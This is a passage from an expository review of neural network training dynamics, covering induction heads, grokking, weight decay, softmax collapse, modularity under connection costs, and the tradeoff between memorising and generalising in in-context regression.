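*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) simplifies a similar problem further. In its simplified transformer, 19 numbers describe the relevant state, and three of them together make up an induction head. The loss dropped as these three grew. When training could change only those three, the induction head formed at least as quickly. This is fairly strong evidence against the by-product account in that setting, because the head had no other structure to be a side effect of, and the reduction in loss it brought was enough for it to form.

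### Stages in a measure of complexity

Most networks contain structures that nobody understands yet. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for a general measurement that would show when something in a network changes, even if they didn't know what. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, they used the learning coefficient λ, a quantity from singular learning theory that describes how precisely the weights must be set.

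λ is defined using V(ε), the volume of weight settings near a low point of the loss that raise the loss by at most ε. In simple cases, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε becomes small. For a single weight w with loss w², the allowed range has width 2ε^(1/2), so λ is ½. For a loss of w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is ¼. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the range by a factor of 10 for w² but only about 3 for w⁴. In a flatter valley, the weights need less precision and λ is lower.

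Real networks have too many weights for a direct calculation, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ by letting the weights wander randomly near their current values w*:

λ̂ = nβ(average loss during the walk − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of examples and β is a constant that sets how freely the weights can move. The estimate is low when moving them raises the loss only slightly. They computed the estimate throughout training and treated each plateau in its curve as a boundary between stages.

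A language model with about 3 million parameters went through five stages during training. It first learned which tokens tend to follow others, then learned common longer sequences. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, when in-context learning also improved. A model with about 50,000 parameters was trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned the best answer it could give without using the examples, then learned to use them, and later specialised in the kinds of problem it had trained on. Training with other seeds gave similar stages.

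Impressively, a measurement with no information about attention heads separated these stages. But the evidence is limited, because Hoogland and colleagues divided the run first and then looked for matching changes, which they found for most stages but not all. The theory also defines λ at a minimum of the loss, which a network in training has usually not reached, though they say their estimates were stable.

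The direction in which λ moves matters for the cost-threshold account. Under the free-energy formula, a structure that lowers the loss but raises λ is favored only when there is enough data. λ rose in some stages and fell in others. If a stage lowers both the loss and λ, the formula favors its end point over its starting point for any amount of data, so complexity can't explain why the network took so long to get there. Slow search would be a better explanation. This argument assumes that the formula applies to ordinary training, which Hoogland and colleagues support only by analogy.

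### Changes that the average hides

The induction bump shows up in the average loss because repeated text is so common. Sudden changes on rarer tokens can disappear in the average, and so can changes that help on some tokens and hurt on others, as with "Dursley" and "Mrs Potter". *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding breakthroughs that a smooth loss curve conceals. However, because the training data can be divided in so many ways, some groups of examples will show a sudden drop by chance. A hidden drop is more convincing if it also appears in runs with other seeds, or if researchers can find the part of the network that produced it.

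### An abrupt structure and a gradual one

Two studies from 2026 show that structures can form in different ways even when researchers choose a task with only one good solution. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) designed a task that isolates what an induction circuit does. The context is a list of random vectors. The last vector, the query, correlates with one earlier vector at an unknown position, and the network has to output a fixed transformation of the vector that follows this match. Each example uses new vectors, so the network can't memorise pairs.

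In a typical run with a context of eight vectors, no head resembled either part of the circuit at step 120. By step 200, heads in the earlier layer had become previous-token heads, heads in the later layer had become induction heads, and the loss had dropped. Gonon and colleagues saw the same pattern with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers. One-layer networks never solved the task, although their heads moved slightly towards both roles. The circuit therefore needed at least two layers, but increasing the depth from 2 to 32 layers made no difference to whether it formed.

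Networks failed to solve the task under some training settings, but every network that solved it used this circuit. On harder versions, with weaker correlations or longer contexts, the circuit formed later and more gradually. The same circuit can therefore form suddenly in one experiment and gradually in another. The circuit was also fairly general. Gonon and colleagues froze it, retrained only the input and output layers on handwritten characters, and reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation that training from scratch needed.

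This reliability is partly due to the task, which offers almost nothing else to learn. In ordinary text, a network can lower its loss in thousands of ways, and an induction circuit competes with all of them for capacity. The experiment shows that adding layers doesn't prevent the circuit from forming when its benefit is large, but it doesn't test what happens when the benefit is small.

Farrugia-Roberts found no such jump in the three-state sequences used as the worked example. Instead, the improvement was smooth and roughly followed a power law of training steps for about 30 million steps. The curves seem to have several sections with different exponents, so a single power law describes them only approximately.

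The later worsening could happen without any loss of structure. If a network's internal value rises towards 1 while the ideal value is 0.95, its distance from the ideal shrinks to zero, then grows and levels off at 0.05. Farrugia-Roberts proposed a model of this kind and predicted the levelling-off before it appeared, although a simplified version did not fit the measured curve closely.

A power law has no natural starting point. If the error is proportional to 1/√n, it halves whenever the number of steps n quadruples, whether the run is at step 10,000 or step 1 million. A researcher who counts the structure as present once the error falls below 0.01 can identify the step at which that happens, but a different cut-off would give a different step.

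The choice of axes also affects how sudden a change looks. If such an error falls from step 1,000 to step 10 million, 91% of the fall has happened by step 100,000, which is 1% of the run. This looks like a sudden early drop on ordinary axes and becomes a steady slope only when both error and time are on logarithmic scales. The induction window covers 1–2% of training for a large model, but the number of tokens doubles during it, from 2.5 to 5 billion. The window is more than an effect of the axes because the loss has a bump and the heads change at the same time. Without such evidence, a steep-looking curve could easily be an effect of the axes.

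### Why timing does not reveal the cause

In most of these runs, the kind of data and the weight penalty stay the same, so the objective and its best solution do too. If the best solution contains an induction head at step 100,000, it also contained one at step 1. When a structure appears late in such a run, its timing therefore depends on the path that training takes, not on a change in the best solution.

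That seems to favor the search account, but a cost account can also explain a late and sudden onset if it compares benefit and cost at each moment of training. The benefit of a single part depends on what the rest of the network is doing. An induction head's matching brings little benefit before a previous-token head exists, and much more afterwards. The induction head may also take over capacity that the network was using for common word pairs. By-product explanations are harder to defend for induction heads because the loss falls so much when they form, but researchers have not examined many other structures in this way.

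Chance makes a single run still harder to interpret. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) found that, for a class of simplified transformers, the starting weights determine which circuit forms when several can solve a task. Sharp boundaries separate the starting weights that lead to different circuits, so two runs that start almost alike can end with different structures. A circuit may be absent from a run because it exceeded the cost threshold or because the run started on the wrong side of such a boundary.

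The length of the run matters in the same way. If Nanda and colleagues had stopped training after 5,000 epochs, their network would have failed on most new pairs of numbers. They could not have told from its test accuracy whether it needed another 5,000 epochs or would never learn to add.

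## Experiments that change the price of a structure

Researchers can test whether a structure depends on its price by changing the price while keeping the network the same size, then checking whether the structure appears or disappears. Many of these experiments use grokking, a late jump in accuracy on unseen examples, and usually train the network on modular addition. A network can fit the training data for this task either by memorising the training pairs or by learning a general circuit. The price of each solution could determine which one the trained network ends up with.

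### When the general circuit becomes cheaper

A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Once it gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by scaling up all its logits, because that raises the probability of the right answers. Larger logits normally need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. When two circuits fit the training data, weight decay should strengthen the more efficient one and weaken the other.

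Memorising takes extra weight for every extra example, whereas the general circuit already answers new examples correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general circuit needs 1,500 units of squared weight to produce a given logit, and memorisation needs 1 unit per example. Memorising then needs less squared weight until the dataset reaches 1,500 examples, and more beyond that. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size.

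The strength of weight decay doesn't affect this comparison because it multiplies both penalties by the same factor. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that the critical size would be the same under strong and weak weight decay. In the two-weight chain, by contrast, the connection competed with having no connection, so a strong enough penalty could remove it.

A small simulation tested the effects of efficiency and learning speed separately. Two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits, and training adjusted only how strongly the network used each. When the general table was more efficient but started with a much smaller weight, its weight began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, and the test loss fell late. When it was less efficient, its weight never grew. When it was more efficient and both tables learned at the same speed, the test loss fell together with the training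 loss. In this simulation, the general solution won only if it was more efficient, and how long that took depended on learning speed.

Varma and colleagues then measured how much weight real networks needed to produce a given logit, using one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 113. They got pure memorisation by training networks on random answers, which leave nothing to learn except the individual examples. For the general circuit, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the output came from the trigonometric method that Nanda and colleagues had worked out. As predicted, memorising networks needed more weight for the same logit as the number of examples grew, and general networks did not. This gives the cost-threshold account a measure of cost that doesn't depend on when the structure forms. However, the weight needed varied a lot between seeds, and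 some memorising networks needed less than general ones.

### Losing a circuit that training had already found

A more demanding prediction is that a network that already has the general circuit will go back to memorising if it is trained further on too few examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, the networks did go back to memorising. They still got every pair in the subset right, but their accuracy on the other pairs fell, sometimes to nearly zero. The researchers call this ungrokking. The change came within a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. They found the same result on most of the other arithmetic and algebra tasks they tried.

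As with Dong's parity circuits, slow search can't explain why the network lost a circuit that training had already found. The parameter count can't explain it either, since it didn't change. Someone who counts data as part of scale could reply that scale did shrink, but that doesn't explain why the cost of memorising should grow with every example while the cost of the general circuit doesn't. Varma and colleagues had predicted both this difference and the loss of the circuit from the same argument.

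Near the critical dataset size, both circuits should be about equally strong, and a network might end up with a mixture. Varma and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended with middling accuracy on unseen pairs. One other run, with 1,532 pairs, reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100% as the total size of its weights suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect it had found a more efficient version of the general circuit. These results support the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allowed for such mixtures but did not require them.

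The critical size also depended on where training started. One network trained from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 pairs. Networks that started with the general circuit still had that accuracy after further training on only 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues concede that a single critical size is "an oversimplified concept".

On small datasets, networks that started with the general circuit always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. The random starts had therefore missed a better solution, as can happen in the three-weight chain. So even the best evidence for a cost threshold includes a range of dataset sizes in which the general circuit would lower the training loss but training from scratch has trouble reaching it.

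Weight decay affects when the jump comes. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024), networks with low weight decay generalised later than networks with high weight decay (2.0). In the two-weight chain, by contrast, adding weight decay slowed learning. The results probably differ because a grokking network has a memorised solution for weight decay to erode.

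### Grokking with no penalty on the weights

The biggest problem for the efficiency explanation, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that networks can grok without weight decay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons to add numbers modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight penalty. Performance on unseen pairs still improved late, and the total size of the weights grew during training.

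They attribute the delay to lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear approximation of itself:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

Here w₀ stands for the starting weights, and the slopes ∇f(w₀, x) act as fixed features of the input x. A lazy network learns only how to combine these features, which can be enough to fit the training data at least roughly. Later the weights move far enough for the features to change, and the network starts to generalise.

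Kumar and colleagues controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. With an α of 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to produce the same change in output, so the network can fit its data while barely changing its features. They also adjusted the learning rate so that early training went at the same speed for every α. A larger α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. In the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, the delay nearly vanished at an α of 0.15. Adjusting α also worked on handwritten digits, without changing the initial size of the weights.

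Delayed generalization also requires the right amount of data. In another task, the network had to learn a quadratic function of D inputs. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. For 100 inputs, a network trained on very roughly 100 to 10,000 examples can therefore fit its training data lazily, do badly on new data, and improve later. With much more data, the training and test loss fall together.

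*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) disagrees about regression tasks, in which the network predicts a number rather than a category. It accepts that classification can grok without weight decay but says that, as far as its authors know, regression can't. Kumar and colleagues' quadratic task looks like a counterexample, but the two papers may define grokking differently. Kumar and colleagues look for a delay between training loss and test loss, and consider accuracy misleading for regression.

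The modulo-23 network was trained without weight decay, so the delay can't be the time weight decay takes to erode a memorised solution. Slow learning explains the delay better, which favours the search account. Better features could still have reduced the training loss, though, because Kumar and colleagues describe the lazy fit as imperfect.

### When the arithmetic runs out

Without weight decay, many networks memorise their training data and never generalise. According to Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, the reason is often a rounding error. The usual loss for classification depends on the probability

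p = e^(z_y) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

where z_y is the logit of the right answer and the sum runs over all possible answers. In the standard 32-bit format, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 gives exactly 1. With two possible answers, this happens once the right logit leads the other by about 16. The computer then treats the probability as 1 and the loss as 0, and the right answer no longer contributes to the gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

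Networks get into this state because, after memorising the training data, they can easily lower the loss by scaling up their logits. If the correct logit leads by 5, the loss is 0.0067. Doubling every logit reduces it to 0.000045 without changing any answers. Prieto and colleagues found that, once a network had fitted its training data, its updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the logits, especially in the last layers.

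Their interventions support the diagnosis. More precise arithmetic let the networks generalise further before learning stopped, and less precise arithmetic stopped them earlier. They then replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(z) = z + 1 if z ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − z) if z < 0.

With this change and no weight decay, networks that had been stuck at chance level on modular addition learned to generalise, even though their weights grew substantially. The same happened on other standard grokking tasks. Grokking therefore does not require the total size of the weights to shrink.

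In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each update that points along the current weights:

g_⊥ = g − ((θ·g)/(θ·θ)) θ

where g is the gradient and θ the list of weights. A network trained this way reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. On their view, the main job of weight decay in grokking is to keep logits from growing for no purpose and to keep the arithmetic working. It would then be clearing the path to the general circuit, which is a different role from making that circuit the cheaper choice.

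They also made memorising harder. The standard input for modular addition gives each number its own position in a list of 113 zeros and ones. When they used random strings of only 14 bits instead, training and test accuracy rose together, without weight decay. This fits the rounding explanation, because a network that can't easily memorise is slower to reach extreme logits. But it also fits Varma and colleagues' explanation, because the random strings could make memorising less efficient.

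### Whether a hidden price remains

Varma and colleagues suggested that gradient descent may favour efficient circuits by itself, and that weight decay adds to this effect. For some networks there is a mathematical basis for the idea. In many designs, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, where L is the number of layers. Earlier work that Prieto and colleagues cite proved that, once such a network gets all its training examples right, gradient descent tends to increase

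margin / ‖θ‖^L

where the margin is the smallest lead of a right answer over its closest rival. This is nearly the same thing as efficiency, because it measures how much lead the network gets for the size of its weights.

In a hypothetical two-layer network, circuit A gives a lead of 10 at a weight norm of 2, while circuit B needs a norm of 4 for the same lead. If the norm grows to 8, A gives a lead of 160 and B a lead of 40. A has the lower loss at every norm, so training can still favor it as the weights grow. Growing weights are therefore weak evidence that the norm a circuit needs doesn't matter. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, leads this large make both losses round to exactly zero, and training no longer favors A. This is one way Varma and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues could both be right.

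The experiment with g_⊥ may also limit the total size of the weights. Small steps at right angles to the weights hardly change that size, so the network can lower its loss only by using a nearly fixed amount of weight more effectively, as an efficient circuit does.

None of this applies as easily to Kumar and colleagues' networks, which were trained with squared error. Under squared error, a logit can overshoot its target, so larger logits don't keep lowering the loss. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise with squared error and no penalty, so Kumar and colleagues' counterexample may apply mainly to shallow networks.

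Rounding errors also don't explain ungrokking. If learning had merely stopped, nothing would have caused memorisation to replace the general circuit. The general circuit seems able to form without an explicit weight penalty. When there is one, though, the relative size of the penalty on each circuit is still a good predictor of which one survives.

In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. Early on, the attention heads that influenced the answer were scattered over all the layers. By step 100,000 they were concentrated in the first 16 and last 16, and skipping the heads in the middle layers made almost no difference. They call this change a "spontaneous simplification" of the network. It was spontaneous only in the sense that no one designed it. At least some of the training included weight decay, which could have favoured the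 new arrangement. The example does show that a network with plenty of layers can leave a third of them nearly unused for the task.

### The dispute over the kind of transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, argue that grokking is a first-order transition, a jump from one solution to another. They studied networks trained with weight decay and random noise until their statistics settle, so their theory covers the amount of data, the noise and the width of the network, but not training time.

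In one of their models, a network learns from a "teacher" function that depends on a single direction in the input. For each neuron they track its overlap Φ with that direction. At first, the most probable value is Φ = 0, which means that the neuron has learned nothing specific about the teacher. The outcome depends on the quantity

u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN)

where n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, N the number of hidden neurons, σ the noise level and σ_a the scale of the output weights. When u reaches a critical value, about 30 in their example, new and equally good values appear near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1. Some neurons then specialise while others don't, much as droplets coexist with vapour. With still more data, all of them specialise.

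Width is in the denominator of u, so in this model a wider network needs more data before its neurons specialise. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the structure were a by-product of parameter count. Rubin and colleagues used an approximation that removes the gap between training and test performance, so their calculation describes how the features form but not the late jump in test accuracy.

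*Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022) instead treats grokking as a second-order (continuous) transition in a simpler model. Different models can have different transitions, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they do mean that "grokking is a first-order transition" is too general a claim.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tried to settle part of the question by experiment. Any finite system changes somewhat gradually, so physicists compare systems of increasing size. As size increases, a true transition gets sharper and the fluctuations around it keep growing, while the fluctuations in a smooth crossover level off. Bi and colleagues kept the transformer fixed and enlarged the task, using 13 prime moduli, ten training fractions and 50 seeds for each combination. They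 measured how much of the variation in the network's internal representations lay along the five directions with the most variation.

The change became sharper as the modulus grew, and a statistic that compares the spread between seeds gave a common boundary at about 39% of all pairs. A second set of runs, with moduli up to 397, put it at about 42%. In both sets, a curve that keeps growing fitted the fluctuations much better than one that levels off. This is good evidence against the curve that levels off, but Bi and colleagues did not test every smooth alternative.

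It remains unclear whether the transition is continuous or first-order (a jump). The first set of runs suggested a continuous change. In the second set, the two largest moduli gave a signal typical of a jump, but the results from different seeds still formed a single group. A clean first-order transition should produce two groups near the boundary, one with the structure and one without.

It is also uncertain whether this boundary is a cost threshold. For a modulus of 113, 39% of all pairs would be about 5,000, whereas some of Varma and colleagues' networks learned to generalise with fewer than 2,000. The experiments differ in several ways, but training length is an obvious possible explanation. Bi and colleagues stopped at 40,000 steps, while Varma and colleagues let some runs continue for tens of millions of epochs. The apparent boundary between two phases could partly reflect what training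 can find in the time available.

### Paying for connections

These penalties all depend on the size of the weights. Training can also penalize the number of connections, which may favour a different kind of structure. Ten connections of strength 0.1 that carry the same signal to the same neuron have the same combined effect as one connection of strength 1. Their squares add up to 0.1, compared with 1 for the single connection, so weight decay favours the ten, while a penalty on each connection favours the one.

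In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) studied this kind of price in networks that evolved instead of learning by gradient descent. The best networks in a population of 1,000 were copied more often, with random changes, for 25,000 generations. Each network received eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether certain patterns were present on both sides. A network can do this with two separate modules whose outputs are combined at the end, but it doesn't have to.

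Clune and colleagues compared selection for performance alone with selection for both performance and short connections. The cost of a network was the sum of the squared lengths of its connections, and it affected selection only 25% of the time. They repeated each version 50 times and measured modularity with a score called Q, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network with the same number of connections.

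| Result after 25,000 generations | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The task and maximum network size were the same in both versions, so neither explains the difference. Surprisingly, the networks penalized for connections also performed better. Clune and colleagues suggest this is because these networks had fewer parameters to get right and a change to one module was less likely to disturb the other.

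They also searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. Perfect networks appeared throughout the range, including high-cost ones with hardly any modules, so selection for performance alone did not favor modular designs. Among the lowest-cost perfect networks, however, modularity rose as cost fell. Pressure to save connections led the population to designs that it rarely found otherwise, so here too the cost affected the search as well as the final choice.

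Several controls make the result more convincing:

- Charging for the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results.
- A random number as the second goal did not produce the same modularity, so the effect doesn't come from merely having two goals.
- Shuffling the positions of the inputs still left a median Q of 0.35, so the layout of the pixels wasn't responsible.
- Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not produce modular networks when selection was for performance alone.

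The mutation control is especially useful. It makes sparse networks easier to come by without rewarding them, and that was not enough.

Modularity also helped when the task changed. Clune and colleagues took networks that had evolved to detect patterns on both sides and switched the task to detecting a pattern on either side. The networks that had evolved with a connection cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. But selection had not rewarded adaptability in the original task, so this advantage can't explain why the modules formed there.

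These modules are a by-product of saving connections, not of scale. Clune and colleagues consider comparing them to a spandrel, the biologists' term for a trait that arises as a side effect of selection for another. The cost-threshold account needs a small adjustment to fit them, because splitting a network into modules saves connections, whereas a circuit for addition uses up weight and has to lower the loss enough to make up for it. Modularity rose even on a task that can't be split into a left and a right half, although it rose less than on the task that can. A structure can therefore form because it uses few resources, even when the task itself gives little reason for it.

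This result comes from evolution, and gradient descent might behave differently. Clune and colleagues mention older work in which a penalty on connection length made learning networks more modular, but a later study did not get the same result with other learning algorithms. The penalty alone may not be enough if the training procedure has trouble reaching the designs it favors.

When connections are penalized, "network size" can also mean either the number of connections a network could have or the number it uses. The eight-pixel networks could have up to 106 connections with or without the penalty, but those with the penalty used fewer. The same distinction applies to a transformer that has to keep most of its weights at zero. Widening such a model while its number of nonzero weights stays fixed gives it more places to put the same number of connections, which may let it keep different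 computations separate. Increasing the number of nonzero weights instead relaxes the limit on connections, so the model can use more of them.

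## Experiments that change the training data

In the cost-threshold account, whether a structure forms depends on how much it reduces the loss as well as on its cost. Researchers can vary that reduction by changing the training data while keeping the network and the weight penalty fixed. If structure depended only on parameter count, these changes should have little effect on it.

Several of these experiments concern in-context learning, in which a network learns a task from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. For linear regression, unlike ordinary text, researchers have a formula for the best possible predictions from the examples, so they can compare a network's answers with those predictions.

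### Two ways to use the same examples

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of eight random numbers, and y = w·x plus noise, where w is a hidden list of eight slopes that stays the same throughout the sequence. The network has to predict each y from the pairs before it. Each choice of w is one task. Before training, the researchers drew a fixed set of M tasks at random, where M is the task diversity. Every training sequence used one of these tasks with fresh inputs and noise.

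One way to solve the problem is to memorise all M tasks and estimate w as a weighted average of them,

ŵ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ, with aᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)²/2σ²).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, j runs over the examples so far, and the weights aᵢ add up to 1. A memorised task counts for more if it fits the examples better. The general solution is ridge regression, which uses no list of tasks. With a single slope in place of eight, it is

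ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

Suppose the training tasks had only slopes 0 and 2, σ² is 0.25, and a new task has slope 1.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every example be x = 1, y = 1.2.

| Examples seen | Memorising estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.66 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 1.18 |

On a task outside the training set, more examples only increase the probability that the memorising solution assigns to the wrong slope. It does better than ridge on a task from the training set. If that task's slope is 2, a single example of x = 1, y = 2 gives a memorising estimate of 2.00 and a ridge estimate of 1.60.

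For any finite M, the memorising solution therefore has the lowest possible training loss. The loss alone does not explain why a network would learn ridge regression instead.

### The diversity threshold

The networks often ended up with ridge regression anyway. In the main experiments, an eight-layer transformer matched the memorising solution when M was at most about 64, and it did badly on new tasks. As M increased, the transformer moved towards ridge regression and eventually solved new tasks almost as well as ridge does. At intermediate values of M, its training loss was visibly higher than the memorising solution would have given.

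This change was gradual. To find a threshold, Raventós and colleagues gave the network more sequences per task without adding tasks. With up to 16,384 tasks, the extra sequences encouraged memorising, but with 32,768 or more, they brought the network closer to ridge regression. The crossover was in the same place whether they doubled the batch size or the number of training steps. They infer that the gradual change would sharpen into a phase transition if the number of sequences per task grew without limit.

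A network that has run out of capacity might store the tasks imprecisely, and this blurred memory could be mistaken for a general method. To check this, researchers blurred the memorised tasks by the amount that worked best on new tasks. The real network still did better than this blurred version.

Weight decay and network size also affected the threshold. Increasing weight decay over three orders of magnitude consistently lowered it, although performance also got worse. This is what we would expect if memorising thousands of tasks requires larger weights than ridge regression does. In a smaller network with four layers, the threshold was only about 2,900 tasks, and adding layers or widening the network raised it. Widening the eight-layer network made no difference, perhaps because it already had enough capacity.

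A bigger network can thus need more varied data before it forms the general solution. That is hard to square with the by-product account.

### When one solution replaces the other

With intermediate diversity in its training tasks, a network can learn the general solution and then lose it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied this in a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters. When they trained it on 16 to 128 tasks, its loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, the general solution, then rose again as the network specialised in its training tasks. With 362 tasks or more, its loss fell towards that of ridge regression and stayed there. With 182 or 256 tasks, the network ended between the general and specialised solutions.

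These thresholds are far below those of Raventós and colleagues. Carroll's group based its threshold on what the finished network resembled, while Raventós's group used the effect of extra training. The networks and training runs also differed. Whichever difference explains the gap, the number of tasks at the threshold isn't a property of the data alone.

Carroll and colleagues explain the switch from ridge regression to memorising the tasks with the free-energy formula from singular learning theory, under which a more accurate but more complex solution becomes preferable only once there is enough data. If more tasks double the extra complexity of memorising and halve its advantage in loss, the switch takes more than four times as many samples. When there are very few tasks, memorising them is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the network should memorise them from the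 start. When there are very many, the switch may take far more samples than training provides.

Carroll and colleagues found that as the number of tasks grew, the loss gap between the two ideal solutions shrank and the networks that memorised became more complex. Their complexity passed that of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the temporary detour began. The researchers measured the reduction in loss separately from the added complexity, but the results match the explanation only qualitatively, and earlier researchers had already observed the switch. The complexity also stopped rising above 32 tasks, which the explanation did not predict. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks memorised their tasks incompletely.

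### Predicting the time of the switch

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same idea into numbers. They used three kinds of problem: linear regression, a classification task, and an urn task in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next one. In the urn task, the memorising solution compares the draws with the urns from training, while the general solution just counts colours. For the preference between the two solutions after N training steps, they use

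η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is how much lower the average loss is for the memorising solution, ΔK is how much more complex that solution is, and γ and α are constants. The difference in loss counts for more as training goes on, but with diminishing returns, because α lies between 0 and 1. The network's predictions should then be a mixture in which the memorising solution has the share 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

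To estimate each solution's complexity, they wrote it as a program, together with any tasks it has to store, and compressed it with several standard tools. The penalty is the smallest compressed size raised to a power β. They fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' outputs.

They used these three constants to predict how networks would behave at 11 levels of diversity and at many points in training, including combinations they had left out of the fit. In all three kinds of problem, the predicted share of memorising correlated at 0.98 or higher with the networks' measured position between the two solutions.

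The formula also gives the time of the switch. The two solutions are equally favoured when η is zero, so

N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL would quadruple the wait. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicted that the time before the switch to memorising would grow faster than the number of urns. It did in the trained networks, and most switching times were close to the predicted curve, but the last two switches came later than predicted.

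Those runs lowered the learning rate gradually. With a constant rate, networks tended to stall partway to the memorising solution, and in the regression task a longer warm-up was enough to bring the stalling back. The objective was the same in each case, so the path training takes evidently matters too.

The complexity penalty in this model is also less independent of the networks' behaviour than the compressed file sizes suggest. Wider networks memorised more and had a smaller fitted exponent β, which Wurgaft and colleagues take as a sign that larger models may penalise complexity less. That is plausible, but β is fitted to the same behaviour it is meant to explain. In three of the classification set-ups, the researchers also had to multiply the program size of the general solution by five to get a good fit.

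### Whether the general solution lasts

Under both theories, a network trained on any finite number of tasks should eventually memorise them. Raventós and colleagues found instead that, above the threshold, their networks kept approaching ridge regression throughout training. The threshold stayed the same even when they trained the four-layer network for 2 million steps, four times the usual length.

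The researchers also recorded when each network came closest to ridge regression before moving away from it. Up to 1,024 tasks, this time grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks made it about 1.9 times as long. Networks trained on more than 1,024 tasks had not moved away by the end of training, although the trend predicted that they would have. The researchers take this sudden break in the trend as evidence that these networks were learning differently, and did not just need more training.

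Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. A network can approach both solutions at once. If its distance from ridge falls from 4 to 3 while its distance from memorising falls from 10 to 6, someone who tracks only the distance from ridge will miss the larger movement towards memorising. They found this pattern in regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks, which still generalised well after 100,000 steps, and they expect that such networks would switch to memorising with enough training. In their view, the threshold is the task diversity at which the switch takes longer than anyone trains.

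Their measurements show movement towards memorising, but not that it continues all the way, and some of their networks stalled. Carroll and colleagues leave the question open, and list limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training as possible reasons for a network to keep using ridge regression. Gradient descent may also not behave as the Bayesian theory predicts here.

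The two solutions may also share parts. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a task that networks could solve either from the context or from memory. After long training they used a hybrid, and the competing strategies shared some circuitry and could boost each other. One solution may therefore become easier to learn because the other has already formed, and a formula that gives each solution a fixed difficulty would not capture this.

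### Facts that compete with web text

A structure can also fail to form because the model learns something unrelated instead. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed ordinary web text with biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all chosen at random, so a model can learn them only by memorising them. The wording of each biography changed every time it appeared. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence and checked whether it completed the fact exactly.

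In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens each, with 320,000 biographies making up 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. At each share, accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero up to a certain model size, then rose quickly to more than 60%. That size was smaller when biographies made up more of the data.

The share had a threshold as well when they kept the model size fixed:

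| Parameters | Biographies | Shares with accuracy near zero | Above that |
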